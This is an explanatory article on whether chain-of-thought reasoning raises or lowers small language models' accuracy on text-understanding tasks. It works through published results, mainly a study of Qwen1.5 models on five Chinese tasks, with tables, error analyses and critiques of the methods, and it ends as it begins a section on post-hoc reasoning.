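# Does step-by-step reasoning help or hurt small language models at understanding text?

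## Direct answers, written reasoning and the tasks they are tested on

A language model extends a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written, so reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer. Someone who wants a model to sort social media posts, or to answer a question about a news article, can ask for a direct answer, which the model gives immediately, or for chain-of-thought (CoT), where the model writes out some reasoning before answering. For small models, CoT raises accuracy on some language tasks and lowers it on others.

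Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for "small". Here, a small model is a generative model with up to about 10 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

An invented example is the post "So the council found four million for a cycle lane nobody asked for. Marvellous." The task is to decide whether the writer supports the cycle lane, opposes it or takes no side.

| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
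|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer only with one label: support, oppose or neutral. Do not show steps. | Reason step by step, then finish with "Final answer:" and one label: support, oppose or neutral. |
| Material | The post, and the cycle lane as target | The same |
| Output | oppose | The writer complains about the cost and thinks nobody wanted the lane. "Marvellous" is therefore sarcastic. Final answer: oppose |

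The two instructions follow the pattern used by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and changed only the instruction between conditions. Direct answers took about one token, while written reasoning averaged 197 tokens for Llama and 245 for Qwen, so reasoning takes more computation even when it helps.

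Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed matters because other changes to the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, repeating the question without any reasoning text changed accuracy on spatial questions by between −3.9 and +2.6 points, depending on the model.

A rationale is an explanation, written by a person or a model, that leads to an answer or justifies it. A chain-of-thought is a rationale that comes before the answer. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer cannot change it.

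### The tasks and the scores

In a natural-language understanding (NLU) task, the answer depends on what a given text means, and the model usually chooses it from a fixed set of labels. The cycle-lane example is stance detection, in which the model decides whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target. In reading comprehension, it answers a question about a passage. In grammatical judgement, it decides whether a sentence is well formed, so the correct answer for "The keys to the cabinet is missing" is no. In entailment, it decides whether a reader who accepts one text would also accept a second. "Priya sold her car in May" entails "Priya once owned a car" but leaves open whether she has bought another.

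Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. It can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 posts oppose a target, 10 support it and 10 are neutral. A model that always outputs "oppose" has 80% accuracy without distinguishing between the posts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision (the share of items given a label that actually have it) with recall (the share of items with that label that the model identifies). The model in this example has an F1 of 0.89 on "oppose" and zero on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is about 0.30.

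### Two results that set expectations

The case for written reasoning began largely with arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two prompts that each opened with a few solved examples. The standard prompt gave a question and its answer in each example, and the other added human-written reasoning between them. The team tested both prompts, without any additional training, on five families of models ranging from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The tasks were maths word problems, commonsense questions and simple symbol puzzles.

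On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 17.9% of problems when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Accuracy fell from 4.9% to 4.1% for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and from 4.0% to 2.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wei and colleagues concluded that written reasoning helped only at around 100 billion parameters and hurt most models under 10 billion. They found that the smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of reasoning.

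Their full results are more mixed than that summary suggests. Step-by-step reasoning lowered PaLM 8B's score by two points and that of Google's LaMDA 8B by seven on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several unstated facts. But it raised PaLM 8B's score from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, which is about as close as the 2022 experiments come to labelling a text.

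Two years later, the focus had shifted from model size to type of task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 with direct answers.

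They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Without solved examples in the prompt, CoT raised the average on mathematical sets from 22.6% to 50.2%, but the average on commonsense sets only from 74.8% to 75.7%. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the output contained an equals sign.

CoT had mixed effects on small models' reading comprehension. On passages from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 68.8% to 71.0%, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 78.1% to 75.1% and Qwen 2 7B's from 66.5% to 61.0%.

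Both papers are now dated, and the size threshold was the first of their findings to stop holding. In the 2024 tests, written reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4%, while it had lowered PaLM 8B's score on the same problems. By then, as Sprague and colleagues noted, developers had begun to include worked reasoning in training. Many small models now have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) compares the two modes on counting items scattered through a passage. In short passages, reasoning raised one 9-billion-parameter model's score from 40% to 100%. But counting is close to arithmetic, so the result fits the 2024 pattern and provides little evidence about stance or grammar.

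### Why the answer for language tasks is open

There are decent reasons to expect reasoning to help models understand text. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer output gives it more computation before it answers. But extra tokens alone do not seem to be enough. When Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with the standard prompt and 14.3% with written reasoning. On the sports sentences, it scored 61.6% with dots and 85.8% with written reasoning.

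So the content of the chain accounts for part of its effect. The writer of the cycle-lane post is annoyed but never says so. A chain that states the annoyance adds it to the text the model uses to pick a label. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) suggests this kind of implicit meaning as one reason why reasoning helps more with subjective labels.

The same mechanism can do harm, because each added sentence may introduce an error that later sentences build on. If the model had begun with "The writer calls the lane marvellous", the rest of its reasoning would probably have led to "support".

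Mehrafarin and Konstas included four language tasks in their comparison, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen for their difficulty. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, CoT | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the natural order of adjectives | 74 | 78 | 60 | 83 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 35 | 57 | 58 | 66 |
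| Picking the sarcastic sentence of two | 62 | 71 | 74 | 76 |
| Picking the humorous edit of a name | 71 | 62 | 54 | 51 |

Scores improve for both models on three tasks and fall for both on one. Each set has at most 250 questions, so a three-point gap is at most seven or eight questions and is weak evidence. The drop from 71% to 62% is harder to dismiss. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that spotting a funny name doesn't require steps that build on one another, so written reasoning adds no useful computation and may lead the model away from its first answer. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it separately.

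Results on other labelling tasks are also split. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), which includes models well above 10 billion parameters, switching on the reasoning mode improved fine-grained emotion labels in 12 of 14 comparisons but gave mixed results on Amazon reviews. Neither the 2022 rule about size nor the 2024 rule about mathematics predicts these outcomes, so researchers have to test each case, as in the experiments with small Qwen models on Chinese tasks.

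### Repaired items and broken items

An average can hide how reasoning changes individual answers. A paired comparison shows these changes by running both prompts on the same items and sorting the items by which prompts produced a correct answer. Here is an invented result for 1,000 posts.

| | CoT right | CoT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 640 | 60 |
| Direct answer wrong | 90 | 210 |

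Direct answering gets 700 posts right and CoT gets 730. The 640 posts that both get right appear in both totals and cancel out, as do the 210 that neither gets right. What remains is an identity:

**change in accuracy = share of items repaired − share of items broken**

In the example, that is 9% − 6% = +3 points. A model that repaired 30 posts and broke none would have the same +3 but would be far safer to deploy.

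The identity also explains why a good direct answer is hard to improve on. Call the direct accuracy *A*. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong answers that reasoning repairs, and *b* the fraction of right answers that it breaks. Then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *b***

Reasoning raises accuracy only if *r* / *b* is greater than *A* / (1 − *A*). At 70% direct accuracy, it must repair wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it breaks right ones, and at 90%, more than nine times. At 22.6%, the direct average on mathematics in the 2024 tests, reasoning could break right answers at three times the rate it repaired wrong ones and still raise accuracy. Differences in direct accuracy alone may explain some of the contrast between mathematics and language tasks.

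Published counts of this kind exist, but mostly for tasks that don't involve text. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) compares a model's answers to questions about audio before and after it rechecks them. Of 1,132 responses, the recheck corrected 99 (8.7%) and made 56 correct ones wrong (4.9%), a net gain of 3.8 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual check on such a result, ignores the items that did not change. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which here gives 43² / 155, or about 11.9. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for variation between training runs, which matters when a study trains its own models.

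The identity holds for accuracy but not for macro-F1, because the effect of one repaired item on macro-F1 depends on how common its label is.

### How a comparison can mislead

The sums above assume that every output contains an answer and that both prompts had the same chance to produce one, but this was often not the case.

**Answers that cannot be parsed.** A scoring program has to find the label in the output, and it normally counts a missing label as an error. A one-word answer is easy to find, but a chain of reasoning may trail off, repeat itself or end without an answer. Wei and colleagues often saw this in small models. When the smallest GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning, it scored 0.9% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the low score must mostly reflect missing answers.

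Unreadable answers remain a problem, though a milder one. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 74.9% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, when it reasoned first, and its unreadable answers rose from 1.1% to 8.6%. If all of those were counted as wrong, accuracy among the readable answers was about 75.7% direct and 74.9% with CoT, and most of the apparent harm disappears. Qwen 2 7B lost 5.5 points on the LSAT passages with CoT, while its unreadable answers rose from zero to 6.7%. Unreadable answers can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. On the same passages, the much larger GPT-4o gained 6.7 points with CoT, but 9.7% of its direct answers were unreadable, compared with none of its CoT answers.

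**Different decoding settings.** Decoding is how a model's next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can give different answers. Both early studies used greedy decoding. Wei and colleagues pointed out that CoT does better when the model samples many chains and the majority answer is used. A study that compares this majority vote with a single direct answer measures the effect of voting as well as reasoning. Sprague and colleagues left multi-pass methods out of their survey and argued that a fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by pooling its answers over several prompts.

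Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may produce, and a limit copied from a labelling task can be far too short for step-by-step reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reasoning that is cut off before the answer line, so the item scores zero whatever the model would have concluded. A tight limit can reverse a comparison between reasoning and direct answers. In *Broken Chains* (2026), one of Google's large Gemini models scored 67% on competition mathematics with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning.

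Truncation is easy to check. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the truncation rate as the fraction of outputs that stop because they reach the token cap. It recommends raising the cap and measuring again when a low score comes with a high truncation rate. In its example, raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut truncation from 3.0% to 0.2% and added 1.14 points of accuracy, a gain as large as some of the differences between direct answers and CoT on language tasks.

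## Five Chinese language tasks, answered directly and with reasoning

Comparing unrelated models makes it hard to tell whether size determines if reasoning helps, because the models also differ in their training. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by testing one family of models at four sizes on the same tasks. They used the chat versions of Qwen1.5, which Alibaba's Qwen team announced in early 2024. The models with 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters count as small here, and the 32-billion-parameter model serves as a larger comparison.

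Each model answered the test items both directly and with CoT. The CoT prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step" and required a last line with "Therefore, the answer is:" followed by the label. The team compared the two methods on the models as released, then again after fine-tuning them on training items from the same task.

### What the tasks contain

The tasks come from the NLU Rationale Collection (NLURC), which Shi and colleagues built from 34 existing Chinese datasets. Hunyuan-Turbo, a large commercial model from Tencent, wrote the rationales. The researchers tested on five of the collection's 11 tasks, using three datasets for each.

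| Task | What its three datasets ask for |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | The stretch of a passage that answers a question; in one dataset, some questions have no answer in the passage |
| Stance | The answer to an opinion question, whether an answer is positive or negative, and the stance of a social media post |
| Topic | The category of a news headline (15 options), a text about an industry (18) or an academic paper's title (13) |
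| Chinese linguistics | The kind of metaphor in a text, if any, and (in two datasets) the kind of grammatical error, if any |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | The right option in a language exam for foreign learners and (in two datasets) in logic questions from civil-service exams |

Reading comprehension is scored by F1, which gives partial credit when the model copies out too much or too little text. The other tasks are scored by accuracy. Each task's score is the unweighted average of its scores on three datasets.

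Some of the task names are misleading. Most of the "stance" task is closer to reading comprehension. Its largest part, with 2,331 test items, is *ReCO* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2020), for which crowdworkers read passages and answered yes, no or uncertain to opinion questions that people had typed into a search engine. In another 2,122 items, the model decides whether the answer to a question is positive or negative. Only 225 items test stance in the usual sense, where the model judges the position that a post on the Chinese platform Weibo takes toward a named target.

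Those 225 posts make up less than 5% of the stance items but account for a third of the stance score. A single post moves the score by about 0.15 points, ten times as much as a single ReCO question. The average therefore doesn't show whether a change in the stance score came mainly from a few dozen posts or from hundreds of search questions.

The commonsense task mostly tests logic. Two of its three datasets, which make up two thirds of the score, are collections of logic questions. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) used expert-written questions chosen to test deduction, and *LogiQA2.0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added newer exam questions. The third dataset, C3, depends more on general knowledge. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) took its questions from exams in Chinese as a second language and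 found that 86.8% of them need knowledge from outside the text.

In one LogiQA2.0 item, most graduates of Ivy League universities join the social elite, and most earn over $200,000 a year. The item also mentions political leaders and scientists who went to these universities. The only option that must be true is that some members of the elite earn over $200,000. This follows because two majorities of the same group have to overlap, and knowing about American universities doesn't help.

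The last task, Chinese linguistics, has two grammar datasets. In both, the model has to identify the fault in a sentence from a list of six or seven, such as a missing component or poor word order, or answer that there is none. Several of these faults depend on Chinese sentence structure, so the results may not carry over to grammar in other languages.

Shi and colleagues also used three commercial language models to clean the labels before testing. Each model labelled the items after seeing eight solved examples, and the team kept the items where the majority label matched the original. A person then checked 500 of the disputed items in each dataset. If more than half had correct labels, the team restored some disputed items. This process removes mislabelled items, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard for strong models. If reasoning helps most on hard items, the cleaned data would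 understate its benefit.

### The models as released

The next table gives the CoT score minus the direct score, in points, for models with no extra training. A positive number means reasoning helped.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +1.77 | −4.27 | −0.31 | +1.88 |
| Stance | +7.60 | −9.90 | −0.24 | +5.57 |
| Topic | −2.90 | +8.97 | +5.05 | +2.85 |
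| Chinese linguistics | −2.09 | −1.22 | +5.94 | +2.19 |
| Commonsense | −4.65 | +6.15 | −4.43 | −3.30 |
| **Average gap** | −0.05 | −0.05 | +1.20 | +1.84 |
| **Average direct score** | 24.00 | 42.21 | 62.87 | 78.44 |

Shi and colleagues conclude from the averages that CoT increasingly helps the larger models. The averages don't support their other conclusion, that it slightly harms the two smallest. A gap of −0.05 points is equivalent to one item in 2,000, and it results from large effects that cancel out. At 1.8B, reasoning lowered the stance score from 55.3% to 45.4% and raised the topic score from 43.3% to 52.3%. Ignoring the signs, the typical gap at that size is 6.1 points, the largest of the four models.

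Swings this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test items. Even if switching prompts changed whether the model was right on half of all items, which is a generous assumption, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points on commonsense, 1.7 on stance and 1.9 on linguistics. Gaps more than twice that size are hard to attribute to chance. The two-point differences on linguistics could be noise, but the 1.8B model's results on stance and commonsense are not, at least for these prompts. Different wording might still have changed those results, because a model this small may follow one instruction better than another for causes that have little to do with reasoning.

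The 0.5B model's results are weaker evidence than they look, because the model could barely do the tasks. Guessing evenly among the labels would score about 20% on linguistics. The model scored 7.7% directly and 5.6% with CoT, so it must often have produced no valid label or stuck to one that was rarely right. Its biggest gain with CoT was on stance, from 30.4% to 38.0%, but guessing would score at least 33% on that task. Reasoning can't do much harm when the direct answers are no better than guesses, and a gain that ends near the level of guessing is only a small benefit.

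Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the length of the rationales. They argue that a label often depends on one key part of the text, so a model that reasons through all of it has more chances to misread something. To support this, they had annotators classify the errors of a trained 7B model. CoT should therefore match or beat direct answers on tasks with short rationales, such as reading comprehension and stance. On commonsense, where rationales are more than twice as long as in reading comprehension, they found that CoT "consistently harms performance".

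The 1.8B model shows the reverse. Reasoning lowered its scores by 4.3 and 9.9 points on the two tasks with the shortest rationales and raised its score by 6.2 on the task with the longest. At 7B, the two short tasks are ties, which is consistent with the explanation, but the clearest gain is on linguistics, which has the second-longest rationales. Reasoning does lower commonsense scores at the other three sizes, so something about this task probably works against CoT. But rationale length doesn't predict the order of the remaining tasks.

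The losses on commonsense are also odd because two thirds of this score comes from logic questions, and logic was one of the few areas where Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning clearly helped. One possible cause is the 1,024-token limit. The two logic datasets have the longest rationales in the collection, so if the limit cut off any answers, they would have been mostly answers to logic questions.

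CoT helped a 7B model on topics and linguistics, made no difference on reading comprehension and stance, and hurt on commonsense. The average gain of 1.2 points across these tasks is weaker evidence, partly because the scoring favoured CoT. Shi and colleagues used only greedy decoding for direct answers, but for CoT they tried both greedy decoding and sampling and reported the better score. If the two settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of one point, picking the higher score adds about 0.6 points on average, which would be half of the gain.

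### After training on the task

The results were very different after training. The figures below are again the CoT score minus the direct score, this time for models trained with Align, a method that teaches a model to answer both directly and with CoT and weights the two kinds of example separately. Each score is averaged over three training runs.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
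| Reading comprehension | −7.36 | −5.74 | −2.46 | −2.10 |
| Stance | −7.64 | −7.29 | −3.73 | −2.09 |
| Topic | −6.85 | −5.69 | −3.30 | −2.03 |
| Chinese linguistics | −16.90 | −16.50 | −9.80 | −6.64 |
| Commonsense | −18.89 | −20.23 | −15.72 | −5.61 |
| **Average gap** | −11.53 | −11.09 | −7.00 | −3.70 |

Reasoning did worse than direct answering in all 20 comparisons, even though it still had the advantage of the better decoding setting. The explanation based on rationale length also fits the results better here. The three tasks with shorter rationales have similar, moderate losses at each model size, and the two with longer rationales have much larger losses.

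CoT itself did not get worse. Both ways of answering improved with training, and direct answering improved more.

| Average score | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, as released | 24.00 | 42.21 | 62.87 | 78.44 |
| Direct, after Align | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |
| CoT, as released | 23.95 | 42.16 | 64.07 | 80.28 |
| CoT, after Align | 65.50 | 72.40 | 81.81 | 88.08 |

At 7B, training added 25.9 points to the direct score and 17.7 to the CoT score. Shi and colleagues suggest that training mainly teaches a model to pick out the key parts of a text, which is all a direct answer needs, and does less to improve its analysis of the whole text.

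On the commonsense task, the trained 1.8B model scored 77.4% with direct answers and 20.2 points lower with CoT. CoT therefore turned at least 26% of the model's correct direct answers into wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. The same calculation for the 7B model gives at least 17%.

Models trained only to reason before answering did no better than Align models did when reasoning, which suggests that Align does not hold reasoning back by making a model learn two formats at once. At 7B, a model trained only to reason before answering averaged 80.0%, compared with 88.5% for a model trained only to output labels. The gap between these two kinds of model was 12.1 points at 0.5B, 12.6 at 1.8B and 4.4 at 32B. It was slightly wider than the Align gap at every size.

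Reasoning hurt the trained models in every case but one. The 32B model trained with a method called Mix, which teaches both formats as Align does but without weighting them separately, scored 94.67% on commonsense with CoT and 92.86% without. The 94.67% may be a copying error, because it is identical to Align's direct score and far above the other trained 32B models' CoT scores on that task (85.63% and 89.06%).

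The large losses on commonsense may also have a cause unrelated to understanding. Shi and colleagues trained on LogiQA together with LogiQA2.0, an extended version of it. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024) reports that the makers of LogiQA2.0 split its questions at random, putting 80% in the training set. Unless Shi and colleagues removed duplicates, their training data may have included many questions from LogiQA's test set.

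The scores are high enough to make this plausible. The Align-trained 7B model averaged 90.2% on the three commonsense datasets when answering directly. Even with a perfect score on C3, that requires an average of at least 85% on the two logic datasets. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* reports that its best fine-tuned model of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 60.3% on the English LogiQA2.0, and that the much larger GPT-4o scored 74.8%.

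Label cleaning explains some of the difference, since it left 1,225 of the 1,572 test items. But even if the 60.3% model had answered every discarded item wrongly, it would have scored only 77% on the rest. The comparison is loose because the models and the language differ, and the overlap remains an inference. Any overlap would make reasoning look more harmful than it is, because a memorised label is most useful to a model that outputs it immediately. Without the commonsense task, the trained 7B model still loses an average of 4.8 points with CoT.

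### Does reasoning help more as models grow?

Shi and colleagues' main conclusion about inference is that CoT goes from hurting to helping as models get larger. For the models as released, the evidence is two average effects, +1.20 points at 7B and +1.84 at 32B. The effect varies widely across only five tasks, so these averages have standard errors of about 1.9 and 1.4 points, and neither is clearly different from zero.

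The benefit of CoT doesn't rise steadily across the four sizes on any single task either. On topic classification, it shrinks from 9.0 points at 1.8B to 2.9 at 32B. CoT beat direct answers on two of the five tasks at each of the three small sizes, and on four of five at 32B. That is some evidence that the 32B model is different, but it doesn't show a gradual trend among small models.

In the trained models, the average gap shrinks with each increase in model size, from 11.5 points to 3.7. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that CoT could become useful in trained models larger than 32B. However, a gap in points tends to shrink whenever both scores approach 100. Measured from a perfect score, the shortfall with CoT was 1.50 times as large as with direct answers at 0.5B, 1.67 times at 1.8B, 1.63 times at 7B and 1.45 times at 32B. By this measure, reasoning hurt the largest model about as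 much as the smallest, and there is little reason to expect CoT to overtake direct answers in larger models.

By the same measure, the models as released fit the trend better. CoT left their shortfall unchanged at the two smallest sizes and cut it by about 3% at 7B and 9% at 32B.

Qwen1.5 is nearly three years old, and newer small models learn to reason differently. Qwen3 models have a switchable reasoning mode called thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learn from larger models in the family to answer with and without thinking. Switching it on or off therefore compares two trained behaviours, whereas Shi and colleagues compared two prompts when they tested the released models.

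Studies of Qwen3 disagree on how the benefit of thinking changes with model size. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests whether models follow checkable instructions in 14 Indian languages. Thinking made almost no difference to the 0.6B model and added roughly five to eight points for larger models, up to 32B, with no sign that the gain grew with size among them. This suggests that thinking helps only above a minimum model size, and that more parameters beyond that don't increase the benefit, although following instructions is not the same as understanding a text.

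*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found a higher minimum model size for thinking to help. Its models compared sentences with candidate translations into formal logic and picked or ranked the closest ones. Thinking barely changed the 8B model's accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly, but it raised a 30B model's accuracy by up to six points.

The effect of thinking also depends on the kind of meaning being tested, even within one set of models. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking significantly improved Qwen3's accuracy on figurative language at every size from 4B to 32B. The 8B model also gained 17.5 points on interpreting indirect answers, such as replying to an invitation with "I have an early start tomorrow". But on word scales, such as warm and hot, the direction of the effect varied with model size. A listener who hears that the soup is warm usually assumes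 that it isn't hot. Thinking made the 4B model draw such inferences 7.7 points less often, but increased them by 5.5 points at 8B and 4.0 points at 32B.

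## Explanations that are coherent but reach the wrong answer

After training with Align, the 7B Qwen1.5 model sometimes got an item right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 such items from the stance task and 200 from the commonsense task. Annotators, all Chinese-speaking graduates with knowledge of language processing, read each reasoning chain and sorted its error into one of four types. The examples in this table are invented and use the earlier post about a cycle lane that "nobody asked for".

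| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The model misses or misapplies general knowledge, a fact or an implied meaning | It takes "Marvellous" as praise |
| Logical | The model reads the text correctly but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | It notes that the writer dislikes the lane, then concludes that the writer supports it |
| Context | The model overlooks a relevant part of the text or connects a statement to the wrong thing | It takes "nobody asked for" to be about the council |
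| Linguistic | The model gets the grammar wrong, such as a negation or a pronoun | It reads "nobody asked for" as "somebody asked for" |

Most of the errors were errors of understanding, even though logic questions make up 48% of the commonsense test items. Shi and colleagues found this surprising. They describe the faulty chains as complete and logically consistent, except for a small misreading that the later steps build on.

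### Two chains, each with one misreading

One of the two chains they print is about a social media post that reads "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk." The target is a ban on motorcycles and electric cycles. The writer supports the ban because one of these vehicles hit them, so the correct label is "supportive". The model's chain, in paraphrase, goes like this:

| Chain | Check |
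|---|---|
| The post contains the word "support". | True |
| **So the writer supports riding electric cycles on the sidewalk.** | **The misreading: the writer supports the ban** |
| The ban restricts these cycles to protect pedestrians. | Reasonable |
| Supporting cycles on the sidewalk goes against the aim of the ban. | Follows from the misreading |
| The writer is against the ban. | Follows, and is wrong |

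In the other item, a man says his company finishes work at 4:30 on Thursdays and 5:00 on other days, and that he isn't sure about overtime at weekends. The question is when he finishes on Saturdays, and the correct option is "uncertain".

| Chain | Check |
|---|---|
| Work ends at 4:30 on Thursdays and at 5:00 on other working days. | True |
| The man isn't sure about weekend overtime. | True |
| **He is unsure only about overtime, so without overtime his Saturday hours are fixed.** | **The misreading: the only weekend work he mentions is overtime** |
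| Other weekdays end at 5:00, so Saturday does too. | Follows from the misreading |
| He finishes at 5:00. | Follows, and is wrong |

Someone who read only the chain, without the original text, would have little reason to doubt either answer.

Shi and colleagues class both as errors of understanding, but their error types overlap. The electric-cycle chain connects "support" to the wrong thing, which also fits a context error. The Saturday chain generalises from weekdays to a weekend, which could also count as a logical error because their definition includes incorrect generalisations. The exact share of understanding errors therefore depends on how the annotators classified such cases.

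Two other studies also found that bad inferences were less common than other errors. *Beg to Differ* (2025) covers much larger models, whose reasoning sometimes failed to support their conclusions. Human annotators traced these failures mainly to unsupported claims and ambiguous facts, and less often to illogical steps. Such failures were at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones, so the Chinese results may not carry over fully to English. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) covers Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, tested in English. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed reasoning steps by hand. With the ordinary prompt, 14% were invalid inferences, 25% contained made-up information and 60% contained a wrong calculation, a wrong number or a misused fact.

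### Why reading more could mean misreading more

The two chains fit Shi and colleagues' view that reasoning does harm by making the model interpret more of a text than the label depends on. In the electric-cycle post, the word "support" is enough for a direct answer, because the prompt names the ban as the target. When the model writes a chain, it also has to state what the writer supports, what the ban is for and how the two relate, and it can get any of these wrong.

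A toy calculation shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose a chain contains five readings of a text and each is correct 97% of the time. The chance that all five are correct is:

**0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86**

A direct answer that depends on one equally reliable reading would be right 97% of the time. Reasoning would then lower accuracy by 11 points, even though the model reads each passage equally well either way.

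This calculation assumes that the five readings are independent. If misreadings cluster in the same difficult texts, more chains could be free of them, up to 97%. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that every mistake ruins the answer. If half of the mistakes were corrected or harmless, the chain would reach the right answer about 93% of the time, and the loss would shrink to about four points.

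Asking small models to check their work doesn't seem to help. Advani tried prompts that told the models to critique their reasoning or verify each step, and these made the reasoning slightly worse on average and lowered its quality in 78% of the conditions tested. There is some theoretical reason to expect self-correction, though. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* shows mathematically that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, corrects errors better when it uses its earlier steps than when it treats each step separately.

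The toy formula fits the trained 7B model's scores reasonably well. If each reading is as reliable as the model's direct answers, its CoT score corresponds to about 1.7 readings on stance and about 2.9 on commonsense. The explanation predicts a higher number for commonsense because those rationales are roughly twice as long. But a formula this flexible could fit many patterns, and it doesn't explain why the same model's stance scores were tied before training, when a chain also covered more text than a direct answer needs. Explaining the change after training requires Shi and colleagues' separate suggestion that training mainly improves the reading of key passages.

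### What the sample leaves out

In all 400 items, the answer was right without reasoning and wrong with it. Even if chain-of-thought were the better method overall, it would make some right answers wrong, and annotators would find errors in those chains. The sample contains no wrong answers that reasoning corrected, so it can't show how often a fuller reading of the text corrects an answer.

It also can't show that misreadings are rarer in direct answers, because a direct answer contains no explanation for annotators to inspect. If a model labels the cycle-lane post "support" without reasoning, it may have missed the sarcasm just as it would with step-by-step reasoning, but nobody can tell from the label.

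A more serious gap is the lack of chains that reached the right answer, since those may also contain misreadings. Advani collected 10,734 chains from the three models and had three larger language models score each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). A chain counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Flawed reasoning accompanied 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. Averaged over the models, the rate was 51% on school science questions, 55% on GSM8K's maths problems and 68% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

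These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. One wrong step makes a four-step chain flawed, because its average is 0.75, but a five-step chain with one wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. The judges also agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Whatever the true rate is, finding a misreading in a wrong chain does not show that it caused the wrong answer. The cause is fairly clear in the two printed examples, where the answer follows directly from the misreading, but it is unknown how many of the other 398 are like that.

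A fair test would sample items that both methods got right, items that both got wrong, and items where reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Two annotators would mark every misreading in each chain without knowing whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers would measure the annotators' agreement. If over-reading is the cause, misreadings should be more common in chains that changed a right answer to a wrong one than in equally long chains that ended in the right answer.

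Researchers could also ask the model to reason about only the key passage. If over-reading explains the loss, most of it should then disappear. Another test could separate the effect of the written reasoning from the model's existing tendencies, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in their "Cross-CoT" experiments on tasks where human labels vary. Here, researchers could give the same faulty chain to a second model that had answered correctly without it and see whether its answer changed.

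### Answers that come before the reasoning

The over-reading explanation assumes that the chain determines the answer. A competing explanation is that the answer is often fixed before the model starts writing, and the chain only justifies it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

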